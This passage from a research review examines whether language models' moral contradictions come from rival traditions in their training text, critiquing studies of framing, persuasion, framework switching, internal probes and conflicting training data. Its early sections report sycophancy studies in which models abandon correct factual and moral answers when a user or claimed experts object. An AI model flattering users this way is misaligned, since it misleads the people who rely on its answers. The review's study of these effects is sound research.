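Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models moral and factual questions in the same format, with two options labelled A and B. They then added a line claiming, without giving a reason, that experts or most people favoured one option. The 1,000 factual questions came from TruthfulQA and MMLU, and the 2,000 moral ones came from ETHICS, a collection of short cases with agreed verdicts. The models included GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 series, all of which are now old.

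When the added line strongly endorsed the wrong option, the models abandoned 31.8 per cent of their correct factual answers and 37.1 per cent of the moral answers that matched the agreed verdict. According to the study's text, the moral rate was higher in all nine models, but its results table shows this in only seven. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, abandoned 67.9 per cent of its correct factual answers and 11.5 per cent of the moral ones.

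The gap grew when the researchers considered only answers to which the model gave a probability above 0.9. In the seven models whose probabilities were available, the rates were then 19.3 per cent for facts and 41.2 per cent for morals. Restricting the answers in this way is close to matching on margin, and no other study discussed here reports such a large excess for morals.

These confident answers are hard to interpret because, before any pressure, the models matched the agreed moral verdict only 50.3 per cent of the time. GPT-4o matched it 48.6 per cent of the time. The correct option was A in half of the questions and B in the other half, so a model that always chose the same letter would score 50 per cent, possibly with high confidence. Its answers would not express a moral view, so their high probability would not show how firmly it held one.

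Chance-level accuracy could also explain the study's main conclusion, that models cannot tell good moral advice from bad. The models corrected 36.8 per cent of their "wrong" moral answers under pressure towards the agreed verdict, and abandoned 37.1 per cent of their "right" ones under misleading pressure. On factual questions, they followed helpful pressure 40.2 per cent of the time and misleading pressure 31.8 per cent. But if a model's moral answers are unrelated to the agreed verdicts, correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one both just mean giving up its first answer. The two rates should then be equal on any subject.

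We can avoid relying on the agreed verdicts by counting every reversal under contrary pressure, whether the first answer was right or wrong. From the study's figures, the average reversal rate is 37 per cent for moral questions and 34 per cent for factual ones. Without Llama 3.2 1B, the rates are 40 and 29 per cent. So models probably did reverse more often on moral questions in this experiment, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which models we include.

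Asking the models to reason briefly before answering made their answers less stable on both factual and moral questions. Kim and Flanigan found that the rate at which the models abandoned correct answers rose to 47.4 per cent on factual questions and 50.7 per cent on moral ones, a difference of about 3 points.

### Arithmetic in current models

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared moral questions with arithmetic in eleven much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They used 240 moral vignettes from ETHICS and their own arithmetic problems. A model answered a question, a simulated user objected in fixed words, and the model answered again. In a control version, the user asked for a second answer without objecting. Subtracting the control's flip rate from the flip rate after an objection gives the effect of the objection.

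The effect on moral verdicts varied widely between models. When the user expressed a fairly confident opposite opinion, the flip rate rose by 38 points in GPT-5 mini, 26 in Claude Sonnet 5 and 3 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and did not change in Claude Opus 5. Because models differ this much, a single moral contradiction rate for "language models" in general would mean little.

Some of the same models were inconsistent on arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 per cent of its answers to the harder problems when the user only asked again. On the moral vignettes, every model kept its earlier verdict much more often than it would have if the second answer had been independent of the first, but on some of the arithmetic, models kept their answers no more often than that. When the user objected to an arithmetic answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned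 correct answers without writing out any calculation.

These figures do not show that models are less or more consistent on moral questions than on arithmetic, because the researchers choose how hard the arithmetic is, and models reverse their answers more often on harder problems. Nine of the eleven models also ran without visible reasoning, which probably hurts them more on a long calculation than on a short moral case. Disagreement gives a model a slight reason to reconsider, so an objection is not quite an irrelevant change.

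Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict on every vignette 21 times before applying any pressure. An opposing opinion raised the flip rate by about 40 percentage points more on vignettes where at least four of the 21 verdicts differed from the majority than on vignettes where all 21 agreed. If rewording had a similar effect, a set of questions with 15 percentage points more of these close calls than another would show 6 points more flips (0.15 × 0.4). That is about the size of the whole difference between exam questions and value surveys given at the start of this section, so close calls could account for the difference without any specifically moral cause.

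Even on vignettes where all 21 of its verdicts had agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often when given an opposing opinion than in the control. Such vignettes were common enough to account for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. Matching questions on margin therefore removes a large source of difference between domains, but not all the instability.

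### Matters of taste

Most studies of models' taste measure their agreement with people or with each other. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts that were similar in length and free of errors, and asked 14 language models which text in each pair was better. The models chose the text that trained annotators preferred in 53.9 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. That could mean that the models' preferences are unstable, or that they are stable but different from people's. A model that always prefers ornate prose would be perfectly consistent and might still match the annotators in only half of the pairs.

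Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring self-consistency in *Understanding Machine Taste*. They had models compare songs and music videos by K-pop groups, showing each pair five times in each order. Ten judgements per pair are enough to calculate a noise floor and the effect of position, but the researchers combined all the judgements into one ranking per model and studied how far the models' rankings agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement within each group's catalogue ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos.

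The agreement on videos means the models were not choosing at random. It doesn't show how often a model reversed itself on a particular pair, because a ranking that averages ten judgements of each pair can be stable even when individual judgements are not.

The best evidence on taste is still the study by Chawla and colleagues, in which Gemma 4 31B needed more rankings for jokes than for moral dilemmas. The study used only one task of each kind, so the difference could reflect these particular jokes and dilemmas.

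A better test could reuse the material of Liga and colleagues, who placed moral and aesthetic phrases in the same sentence frames. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. They measured the model's preference from the probabilities of 14 favourable and 14 unfavourable answer words, which would give the margin directly. They did not count reversals, so the new test would still need reworded versions of the sentences.

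### The comparison that is missing

The studies that compare different kinds of question meet different parts of the standard set out in the previous section.

| Study | Same answer format? | Margin | Contested and settled questions | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamal and colleagues | Partly; the surveys use graded scales | Not matched | Not separated | Not reported |
| Moore and colleagues | Yes | Not matched | Separated, but only for questions about values | 3,793 before translation |
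| Bonagiri and colleagues | Same scoring, different tasks | Not matched | Not separated | 10,000 moral scenarios; 1,817 other items |
| Balani and Panda | No | Not matched | Philosophy contested, checkable questions settled | 4 of each kind |
| Kim and Flanigan | Yes | Confident answers analysed separately | Approximated by agreement among models | 2,000 moral, 1,000 factual |
| Huang and Zhang | Yes | Measured for each question | Moral cases with agreed verdicts | 240 moral vignettes, plus arithmetic |

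None of them includes a set of contested factual questions, so they cannot show whether models are unstable on all contested questions (the invented result A) or only on contested moral ones (result C).

Result B, in which models are almost as unstable on settled moral questions as on contested ones, looks unlikely for recent models. In Huang and Zhang's vignettes, on whose verdicts people largely agree, a model gave the same initial answer all 21 times in between 175 and 223 of the 240 cases. Superficial edits also do not seem to change moral verdicts much, even in the Reddit disputes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, where blame is often debatable. To choose between A and C, researchers would have to test moral and non-moral disputes in the same way. For example, they would ask whether one poet composed the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* in as many wordings, and with as many repetitions, as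 they ask whether the man may sell the house.

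## Do the contradictions follow the lines between moral traditions?

If a model's moral contradictions come from rival traditions in its training text, its reasons should change with its verdicts. It should argue from the sister's need when it allows the sale of the house, and from the binding force of a promise when it forbids the sale. The same two sets of premises should appear in other dilemmas, and the contradictions should stop when the model reasons from only one set. If the contradictions come from generic instability, the reasons should show no regular pattern, and the reversals should continue even when the model keeps to a single framework, such as utilitarianism. The joint-flip test uses only verdicts, so the reasons are additional evidence.

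A fall in contradictions under a single framework would not show that they came from a clash between frameworks. The model with one stance and random disturbances, for example, changes its verdict between 32 per cent of pairs of wordings. Telling it to consider only people's welfare might push its stance from 0.84 to 2 standard deviations above the tipping point. The flip rate would then drop to about 4 per cent, although the model never had a second outlook to suppress. Contradictions that persist under a single framework are more informative, because a clash between frameworks can't explain them. They could still be inherited if the framework contains a conflict of its own, as a duty-based framework does when a promise to a mother conflicts with a duty to help a sister.

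### One framework, three framings

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models are consistent within a framework. In one of their four scenarios, your dying mother has dementia and asks every morning where her husband is. He died five years ago, but you tell her he is at the grocery store. The other three concern a library budget, a hospital that can fund either palliative care for ten dying children or a clinic that would save 50 adults a year, and firing a remorseful employee.

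For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts in the language of duties (deontology), three in the language of consequences (utilitarianism) and three in the language of character (virtue ethics), without naming the theories. Every prompt ended by asking whether "this" was morally correct. Three fairly small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, answered all 36 prompts. Gemini-based software agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a notation for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers then compared each model's three answers about the same scenario in the same theory's language, two at a time. This gives three pairs per model, so each cell below is a count out of nine.

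| Scenario | Duties | Consequences | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to the mother | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Library budget | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital programmes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total out of 36 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The study's headline rate of 78 per cent comes from 7 conflicts in 9 pairs for lying to the mother. Across all cells, 19 of 108 pairs (18 per cent) conflicted. The language of duties appears to produce the most contradictions only because of that one scenario. Without it, 2 of 27 pairs conflicted for duties, 6 for consequences and 3 for character.

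Contradictions appear to persist within a single framework, as generic instability predicts, but the prompts differ in more than framing. One duty prompt contains the objection that lying to the mother breaks a universal duty, and another contains the objection that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both ask whether this is correct, but the act being judged is different, and the two prompts give arguments for opposite sides.

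Some utilitarian prompts also differ in the facts they present. In one, funding small rural branches does more good than adding convenience for city dwellers. In another, dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian who believed both prompts could approve of spreading the money in the first case and disapprove in the second.

### Contradictions made in translation

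Translation errors can also create contradictions. In the worked example about the mother, one of Llama's answers makes the rightness of the lie depend on motives and consequences. Another makes it depend on weighing honesty against protecting her, and on the long-term effects. In both answers, the lie can be seen as an act of compassion. But the translation turns "depends on" into "if and only if", so the two statements are counted as conflicting because their conditions don't mean the same thing. By this method, "whether we go out depends on the weather" would conflict with "whether we go out depends on the time".

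In the library example, one answer calls supporting the smaller branches morally correct, which the translation records as an obligation. The other says favouring the busy branches could be justifiable on utilitarian grounds, which the translation records as a permission. These records contradict each other because an obligation to support the smaller branches forbids favouring the busy ones. But a morally correct act need not be obligatory, and the second answer goes on to recommend serving every branch.

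The example about the employee has a similar problem. According to one answer, dismissal may be the only correct option if the company values strict rules without exception, while according to the other, it is crucial to explore alternatives first. These conflict only if enforcing the policy rules out exploring alternatives, a premise that Nokhiz and colleagues add and neither answer contains. They attribute this conflict to Llama, although their table of results lists no conflicts for Llama in that scenario.

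None of the three examples contains a plain reversal of a verdict. The translation may also miss real conflicts, because it can give the same idea different symbols in different answers, which leaves them unconnected in the logic. The true number of contradictions could therefore be higher or lower than 19. To find out how much the translation contributes to the count, two teams could translate the same answer independently and count the contradictions between their versions.

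A cleaner experiment would keep the act and the facts the same, name the framework, and ask for a yes or no. Researchers would compare how often the answer changes within one framework, between frameworks, and when the prompt names none. Nokhiz and colleagues compared answers only within a framework and ran each prompt once per model, so they could not measure how often answers change between frameworks or when the same prompt is repeated. The experiment also needs a non-moral standard, such as the written criteria for a film prize. If a model applies those criteria as inconsistently as it applies utilitarianism, it has trouble sticking to standards in general.

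Even this experiment would hold only a moral vocabulary constant, not a living tradition. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts match the theories only approximately. A single sentence about a universal duty to tell the truth is closer to one of MacIntyre's fragments than to a tradition. Asking a model to reason like a utilitarian doesn't give it an intact tradition either, since on his account utilitarianism arose after the older scheme had collapsed. Such tests can therefore provide evidence about weak inheritance but very little about the strong version.

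### Changes of framework while a model reasons

A model's vocabulary often changes as it reasons toward a verdict. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. GPT-OSS 120B then divided 100 points for each step among five moral frameworks. Three were one form each of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The other two derive morality from agreement, one on principles that nobody could reasonably reject and the other on rules that self-interested people would accept.

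Depending on the model, the framework with the most points changed from one step to the next 55.4 to 57.7 per cent of the time. The same framework led throughout in 16.4 to 17.8 per cent of the reasoning sequences. If each step's leader were drawn at random from three equally common frameworks, it would change 67 per cent of the time, and 4 per cent of sequences would keep the same leader throughout. The switching therefore looks more orderly than chance, though a scenario obviously about one kind of consideration could also keep the same framework in the lead.

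At a typical step, the most favoured framework averaged only 24 to 29 points, when an even split would give each framework 20. A small change in the scoring could therefore count as a switch, even if the model had not changed from Kantian to utilitarian reasoning. All three models also moved towards utilitarianism at the third step, where the prompt included an instruction to consider multiple perspectives. Huang and colleagues note that this instruction may itself encourage models to compare costs and benefits.

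It is also unclear whether the models had reasons for switching. Three human annotators judged the switches logically justified in 94.4 per cent of 90 judgements, but the automatic scores were very low. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's sequences averaged 0.191, and that average includes the 17.7 per cent without any switch, which received 1 automatically. The sequences with a switch must therefore have averaged about 0.02. The models may have been using several considerations in an orderly way, which would fit the annotators' judgements, or jumping between unrelated premises, which would fit the automatic scores.

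### Do framework switches predict verdict flips?

The closest evidence comes from a small persuasion experiment by Huang and colleagues. They took 20 sequences that had kept to one framework and 20 that had switched, and challenged each with three persuasive messages. The model changed its judgement in 88.3 per cent of the challenges to sequences that had switched, and in 68.3 per cent of the challenges to those that had not.

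| Kind of message | Steady sequences | Switching sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to consequences | 40% | 80% |
| Appeal to emotion | 70% | 85% |
| Appeal to authority | 95% | 100% |

The largest difference appeared when the message offered the premises of another framework, as the inheritance hypothesis predicts. But each percentage in the table is based on 20 challenges, and the overall comparison treats the three challenges to each sequence as independent. The researchers counted a judgement as changed whenever the model reported a change, even if it had only modified its position. They also did not match the two groups on margin. A difficult scenario could make a model consider more frameworks and also make it easier to persuade, even if switching between frameworks had no effect on the verdict.

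Switching between frameworks has little connection with whether a verdict matches the benchmarks' labels. Sequences that kept one framework were right 63.8 per cent of the time, and those that switched at every step were right 61.8 per cent of the time. Keeping one framework was 6.7 points more accurate in GPT-5 but 2.2 points less accurate in Llama. When six OpenAI models had to reason step by step within one assigned framework, their accuracy fell from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent. This is not surprising, since the labels record ordinary moral opinions, which no single theory reproduces. A model that mixes frameworks may be imitating those opinions fairly well.

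These experiments track the moral frameworks a model uses within one answer, or measure how well an answer holds up under pressure. Testing the inheritance hypothesis requires comparing a model's answers to the same question worded in two ways. A model that switches frameworks within an answer may be more likely to change its answer when the question is reworded, but this study does not establish that.

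### Adding a consideration from one side

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* comes closer to testing whether a tradition's vocabulary can change a verdict. It started from 302 dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, breaks a moral rule. It then varied them by stating the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. In the house example, these changes might be adding a sentence about the operation saving the sister's life, describing her pain, or changing a neighbour to a sister.

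Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Mentioning benefits had the largest average effect, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and family ties. The researchers asked each version 60 times, using three question forms and both orders of the options, so a preference for a letter or position cannot easily explain the shift. The average shift was about as large in models that usually kept the rule as in models that often broke it.

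The verdicts shifted systematically, since random disturbances would have pushed them in both directions. However, all the variations favoured breaking the rule, and a model with a single moral outlook could also give more weight to a benefit once the prompt mentions it. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, the choices of 132 people shifted the same way, by 12.2 points for family ties, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for benefits.

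To distinguish the effect of moral traditions from that of one-sided argument, the experiment would need a variation that stressed the rule, for example by dwelling on what a promise means to a dying person. Two inherited outlooks should then shift the answers in opposite directions, each with its own characteristic reasons. The experiment would also need a control that adds morally irrelevant details, which the researchers say they lack. Without it, we can't tell how much of the shift any extra sentence would have caused. The edits to Reddit posts that changed the idiom and the instructions at the same time are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

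### Verdicts and the reasons given for them

The study of context didn't analyse the reasons for the choices it recorded, and the study of reasoning sequences didn't reword its scenarios. A direct test would reword the scenarios and record both verdicts and reasons. Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions in two wordings each, and the main moral framework in its reasons changes in 300 of them. If the verdict flips in 40 per cent of those 300 questions but only 4 per cent of the other 700, the contradictions follow the frameworks. If it flips in 15 per cent of each group, they don't. The overall flip rate is about 15 per cent in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

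The first result would still not show that the change of framework caused the flips. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's written reasoning often justified an answer it had already reached. If a tendency to answer "yes" determined the verdict about the house first, the reasons and verdicts would change together even though the reasons had no effect on the verdicts.

Researchers could test this by taking the need-based reasoning that the model wrote under one wording, inserting it after the wording that usually produces the promise verdict, and letting the model finish. If the verdict then matches the inserted reasoning, the reasoning can influence the verdict. The inserted text should stop before it states or strongly implies a conclusion, because otherwise the model could copy the answer. Repeating the procedure with questions about historical evidence would show whether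 moral reasoning has any special influence.

### What the model's internal activity shows

Stated reasons can mislead, so some researchers look for the frameworks inside the model. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how the scorer had divided its points at each step. The probes' error was 17 to 22 per cent lower than if they had simply predicted the typical division for that step. But the probes examined the model's activity just after it had written the step, so they may have detected little more than the vocabulary it had just used. When the researchers changed that activity, the link between steady reasoning and accuracy became stronger in Qwen but disappeared in Llama.

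In the experiment on context, the researchers also tried to control how strongly Llama 3.1 8B responds to an added consideration. They averaged the change in internal activity that the added wording caused, then subtracted this average from the model's activity while it answered. The shift towards breaking the rule disappeared, and stronger subtraction reversed it. The reversal suggests that they had found a direction for choosing the rule-breaking option rather than for sensitivity to consequences or family ties. They had built the direction only from cases where the added wording made rule-breaking more likely.

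Neither result shows that a model stores rival moral traditions separately. There is better evidence on the related question of whether it has separate machinery for moral judgement at all. A component that affects how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to the moral content, to the judgement of conduct by any norm, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by testing phrases about morality, manners and other norms with and without that word.

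The ten attention heads that had seemed most specific to moral prompts contribute to evaluative judgements in general. In prompts without the word "morally", they contributed slightly less to moral judgements than to judgements about other norms (a ratio of 0.90, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 0.96). Disabling the ten heads removed a median of 23 per cent of a model's preference for the better version of a phrase when the phrase was moral, and 28 per cent when it concerned other norms. The heads also contributed to judgements about winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is in question.

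Other components mostly responded to the cue word "morally". The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activity as a combination of learned patterns called features. The features that had seemed moral responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a moral phrase ending in the same word. They hardly responded to moral phrases without that word.

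The models represent moral content as such, but it has a small effect on their verdicts. When they were asked to complete a phrase with what it was "a matter of", they named the same standard as human annotators for 81 to 92 per cent of the phrases. Removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested, and it weakened other preferences less or not at all.

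These findings come from models of up to 14 billion parameters completing short phrases. When the models instead chose between options labelled A and B, only 6 or 7 of the 14 were affected more by disabling the located heads than by disabling any of the randomly chosen sets. Many studies of moral contradictions use that format, so the flips they report may depend on other components.

### When moral value affects other judgements

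A model's moral evaluation can also affect its non-moral judgements. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very bad to very good, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. They asked people and models to rate the morality of each act and the grammar of each sentence. People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while Qwen 2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of two correct sentences at −3.77 for one about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 for one about paying for clean water in poor villages.

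The same happened with prices. The researchers placed a watch or a clock in the background of each act and asked what the object was worth. Qwen's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act but only at 0.30 with the object's price on a logarithmic scale. Large commercial models did not show this confusion, though some smaller ones did, including GPT-5.4 nano on prices.

The influence ran mainly from moral value to the other judgements. Qwen's moral ratings agreed closely with people's (a correlation of 0.97) and were unaffected by grammar. But moral value interfered with its price ratings. When Cho and colleagues reversed the part of the model's activity that represented moral value, the correlation between its price ratings and the true values rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

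The overlap was already present in the base models. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from words such as "good", which the training text applies to deeds, sentences and bargains. If so, the models inherited an ambiguous vocabulary from the text rather than a conflict between moral views. The overlap also matters for comparisons between domains, because if a factual or aesthetic control question describes something shocking, its moral content may affect the answer.

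### From shared components to shared instability

Shared components make it more likely that moral and non-moral contradictions have a common cause. Suppose changing a few neutral words in a question alters the output of the heads that Liga and colleagues found. A model uses those heads to judge a broken promise, a rude remark and a careless repair, so the change could affect all three verdicts. Any verdict with a small enough margin would flip, even without a conflict between moral traditions.

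This doesn't prove that the instability is shared. The ten heads account for only about a quarter of the preference, and the flips may come from the rest. They may also arise earlier, when the wording determines which facts the model attends to, or later, when the model turns its preference into a yes or no. And a shared component can receive steadier information on some subjects than on others. If the training text contains conflicting views about promises but not about table manners, the same heads could give unstable verdicts on promises and stable ones on table manners.

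The studies of internal components measured ratings and preferences, not reversals between two wordings, so they don't rule out this possibility. Researchers could test it using moral and etiquette questions on which a model's verdict flips when the question is reworded. They would copy the output of the shared heads from the original wording into the reworded one. If this restored the original verdict equally often for both kinds of question, the flips would have a common mechanism. If it worked for etiquette but not for morality, the moral flips would need another explanation, possibly conflicting moral sources.

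## Does conflicting training text make a model contradict itself?

When a training text answers the same questions in two incompatible ways, a small model can learn both answers. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can control how often each answer appears. Training leads the model to somewhat favor the correct answer over scattered errors, but usually not over a consistent false rule. The evidence about morality is less direct, because it mostly comes from comparing models that are already trained.

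### Mathematics with two answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. One solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next wrong solution would contain a different kind of error. In another version, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same incorrect rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac.

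The obvious test is to check whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one, but this is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose there are ten possible errors and a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its text. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one about 5 per cent. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for being right. Krestnikov therefore added up the wrong solutions:

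aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible errors]

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written, an average of 12 per problem. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50 per cent however many forms the error can take. This is the null, the score expected if training gives the correct answer no advantage.

| Model size (adjustable numbers, or parameters) | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
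|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against random errors was 59.0 per cent, and 59.4 per cent on a separate set of problems, so training favoured it modestly. Against a single false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50 per cent because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability.

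Even after training on text with no false rule in it, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen, while a model with 86 million parameters gave them only 0.3 per cent. The smaller models' low scores in the random-error column therefore don't mean that they preferred errors.

If the split on each problem resembles the average, a model trained on the false rule would contradict itself about half the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The conflict also affected answers when the software always picked the most likely token. The largest models then solved 52.8 per cent of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5 per cent after training with the false rule. Some of this gap arises because random errors divide probability among different wrong answers, so each is less likely to outrank the right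 one. None of these tests reworded a problem, so they show that the models' predictions were divided, but not whether their verdicts change with the wording.

### Which false rules survive?

Krestnikov made the errors predictable without changing the set of wrong answers used for scoring. Each wrong solution added one of ten numbers to a product, and the last digit of one particular number in the problem determined which one was added. A model could then learn which wrong answer went with which problem. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 43 to 45 per cent when the errors were predictable and 54 to 57 per cent when they were random.

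At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still held 65 per cent of the probability when the only alternative was the wrong solution that the rule would produce, so this result doesn't mean the models came to prefer the false system. The lower share could reflect less confidence in the correct answer, which the saved data cannot rule out. The digit also determined which error a wrong solution contained but not whether a solution was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that a cue in the question can switch a model between two systems, as the wording would have to do in the case of the house.

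One of the consistent rules was an exception. It added the same number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, the correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that a false rule will compete equally with the correct answer. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

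Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression. Learning to predict a text is mathematically close to compressing it, and one set of correct rules should take less space to store than many unrelated errors. The correct answer's advantage should therefore grow as the false system becomes more complicated. When the number of false rules rose from one to ten, the correct answer's win rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47 to 90 per cent, but its aggregate share fell from 47.9 to 38.7 per cent. It won more comparisons because the wrong answers' probability was divided among more forms. The prediction failed in the same way in a second experiment, which made a single rule longer. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

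Two rival systems can both survive training if each is consistent. Weak inheritance requires something like this to be true of moral outlooks. But the result comes from mathematics, and Krestnikov found a similar one after consistently replacing "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models preferred the original paragraph to the altered one in only 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons. So inheriting a conflict is not unique to morality. Ethics may differ from arithmetic only in what people write, since real text contains a great deal of consistent moral disagreement and very little consistent false arithmetic. Rival schools of history or economics could have the same effect. Krestnikov did not test any real dispute, and lists such domains as an open question.

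The results don't particularly support strong inheritance, since the consistent systems survived better than the scattered errors. But MacIntyre's fragments are not much like random errors either, because a remnant such as "a promise to the dying is binding" can recur in the same form in thousands of documents.

How often each side appears also matters. The smallest models ranked the false answer above the correct one on 72 per cent of problems when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and on 90 per cent of problems when 80 per cent did. If moral text works the same way, a minority tradition could nearly disappear from a model's most likely answers, and the model would contradict itself less than its sources contradict each other.

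### Conflicting biographies

Models may also favour some kinds of source over others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, further trained LLaMA 2 7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people, in which the facts in one style contradicted those in another. The model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, and gave correctly spelled text a higher probability than misspelled text in 59.5 per cent.

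The preference for newspapers was just as strong, at 64.8 per cent, when the test sentences were written like a novel. This counts against a simple version of the inheritance hypothesis, in which a model takes its answer from whichever texts the question resembles. But this is a single result about invented facts, and moral traditions differ in vocabulary and reasons as well as style.

Li and colleagues think the model prefers newspapers because they tend to agree with other text. To test this, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported one side or the other. The preference vanished when both sides had equal support, and it reversed when nine texts supported the novel's version for every one that supported the newspaper's. The model had apparently learned which style tended to agree with the rest of the data. The researchers did not repeat the experiment in pre-training, so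 their explanation of the original preference is still a hypothesis.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, compared models trained with and without contradictory text. For each of four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, they trained one copy on text that included two incompatible biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. The two biographies might name different universities, for example. They trained another copy on the same text without the contradicting biographies.

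GPT-2 XL computes its prediction in 48 successive layers. Both twins became steadily more certain of the next word until about layer 40, after which the clean twin grew more certain and the twin with conflicting biographies grew less certain. The other three models showed the same pattern. In cases where the conflicted twin gave the contradicting answer, Pham and colleagues then replaced the output of one attention layer with that of the clean twin. Replacing the output of the most effective layer changed the answer in 21 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. On real-world facts the figure was 14 to 43 per cent, so interventions that work on invented conflicts may work less well on natural ones.

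The twins started from the same model and learned about the same people, so the contradicting biographies are the most likely cause of the uncertainty. However, removing those biographies also left the clean twin with less text. Replacing each one with a second biography that agreed with the first would have avoided this flaw.

### The same dilemma in nine languages

A model learns each language largely from different writers, so comparing its answers across languages offers a natural experiment. Where officials routinely demand bribes, people may write about bribery more forgivingly, and a model might learn this attitude along with the language. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) tested this idea in two studies. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, rated the acceptability of various acts from 1 to 5 in nine languages,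 from Danish to Bengali.

The first study used 15 vignettes in which the right answer could depend on how well institutions work, such as paying an official informally for a permit. Another nine were controls about private matters, such as deceiving a friend. For each vignette, Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation of the nine languages' average ratings. This standard deviation averaged 0.188 for the institutional vignettes and 0.200 for the controls, so ratings varied no more across languages for the institutional vignettes (*p* = 0.594).

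In that study, the prompts named the institutional problem openly. The second study added 15 versions that left it unclear how well the institutions worked. Ratings of these ambiguous vignettes diverged more between languages than ratings of the controls (*p* = 0.007). However, Powdthavee's main preregistered comparison, between the ambiguous and explicit versions, was not significant (*p* = 0.086). The divergence between two languages also did not clearly follow the difference between their countries in corruption, rule of law and press freedom (a correlation of 0.16, *p* = 0.206). The correlation rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to exclude it after seeing the data.

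Powdthavee suggests that post-training teaches models to give a uniform response when a prompt openly mentions something like corruption, which hides differences they learned from their training text. Testing base models could check this, but both studies used only finished assistants. Translation is another possible cause of the divergence. The ambiguous vignettes had only direct translations, while ratings of the other vignettes combined a direct translation with a freer, culturally adapted one.

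Even a clear positive result might not show that a model contradicts itself, because the model might take a question in Bengali as a sign that the user lives where permits are hard to get honestly, and judge the bribe accordingly. The null result in the first study also does not rule out inherited moral differences in general, because the controls were moral questions too. If a model had inherited different views about honesty as well as bribery, both sets of ratings would diverge. Neither study included non-moral ratings as a baseline.

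### Is pre-training or post-training responsible?

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) attribute one kind of moral variation to each stage of training. They had 15 models from six families play 100 characters. Each model answered the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

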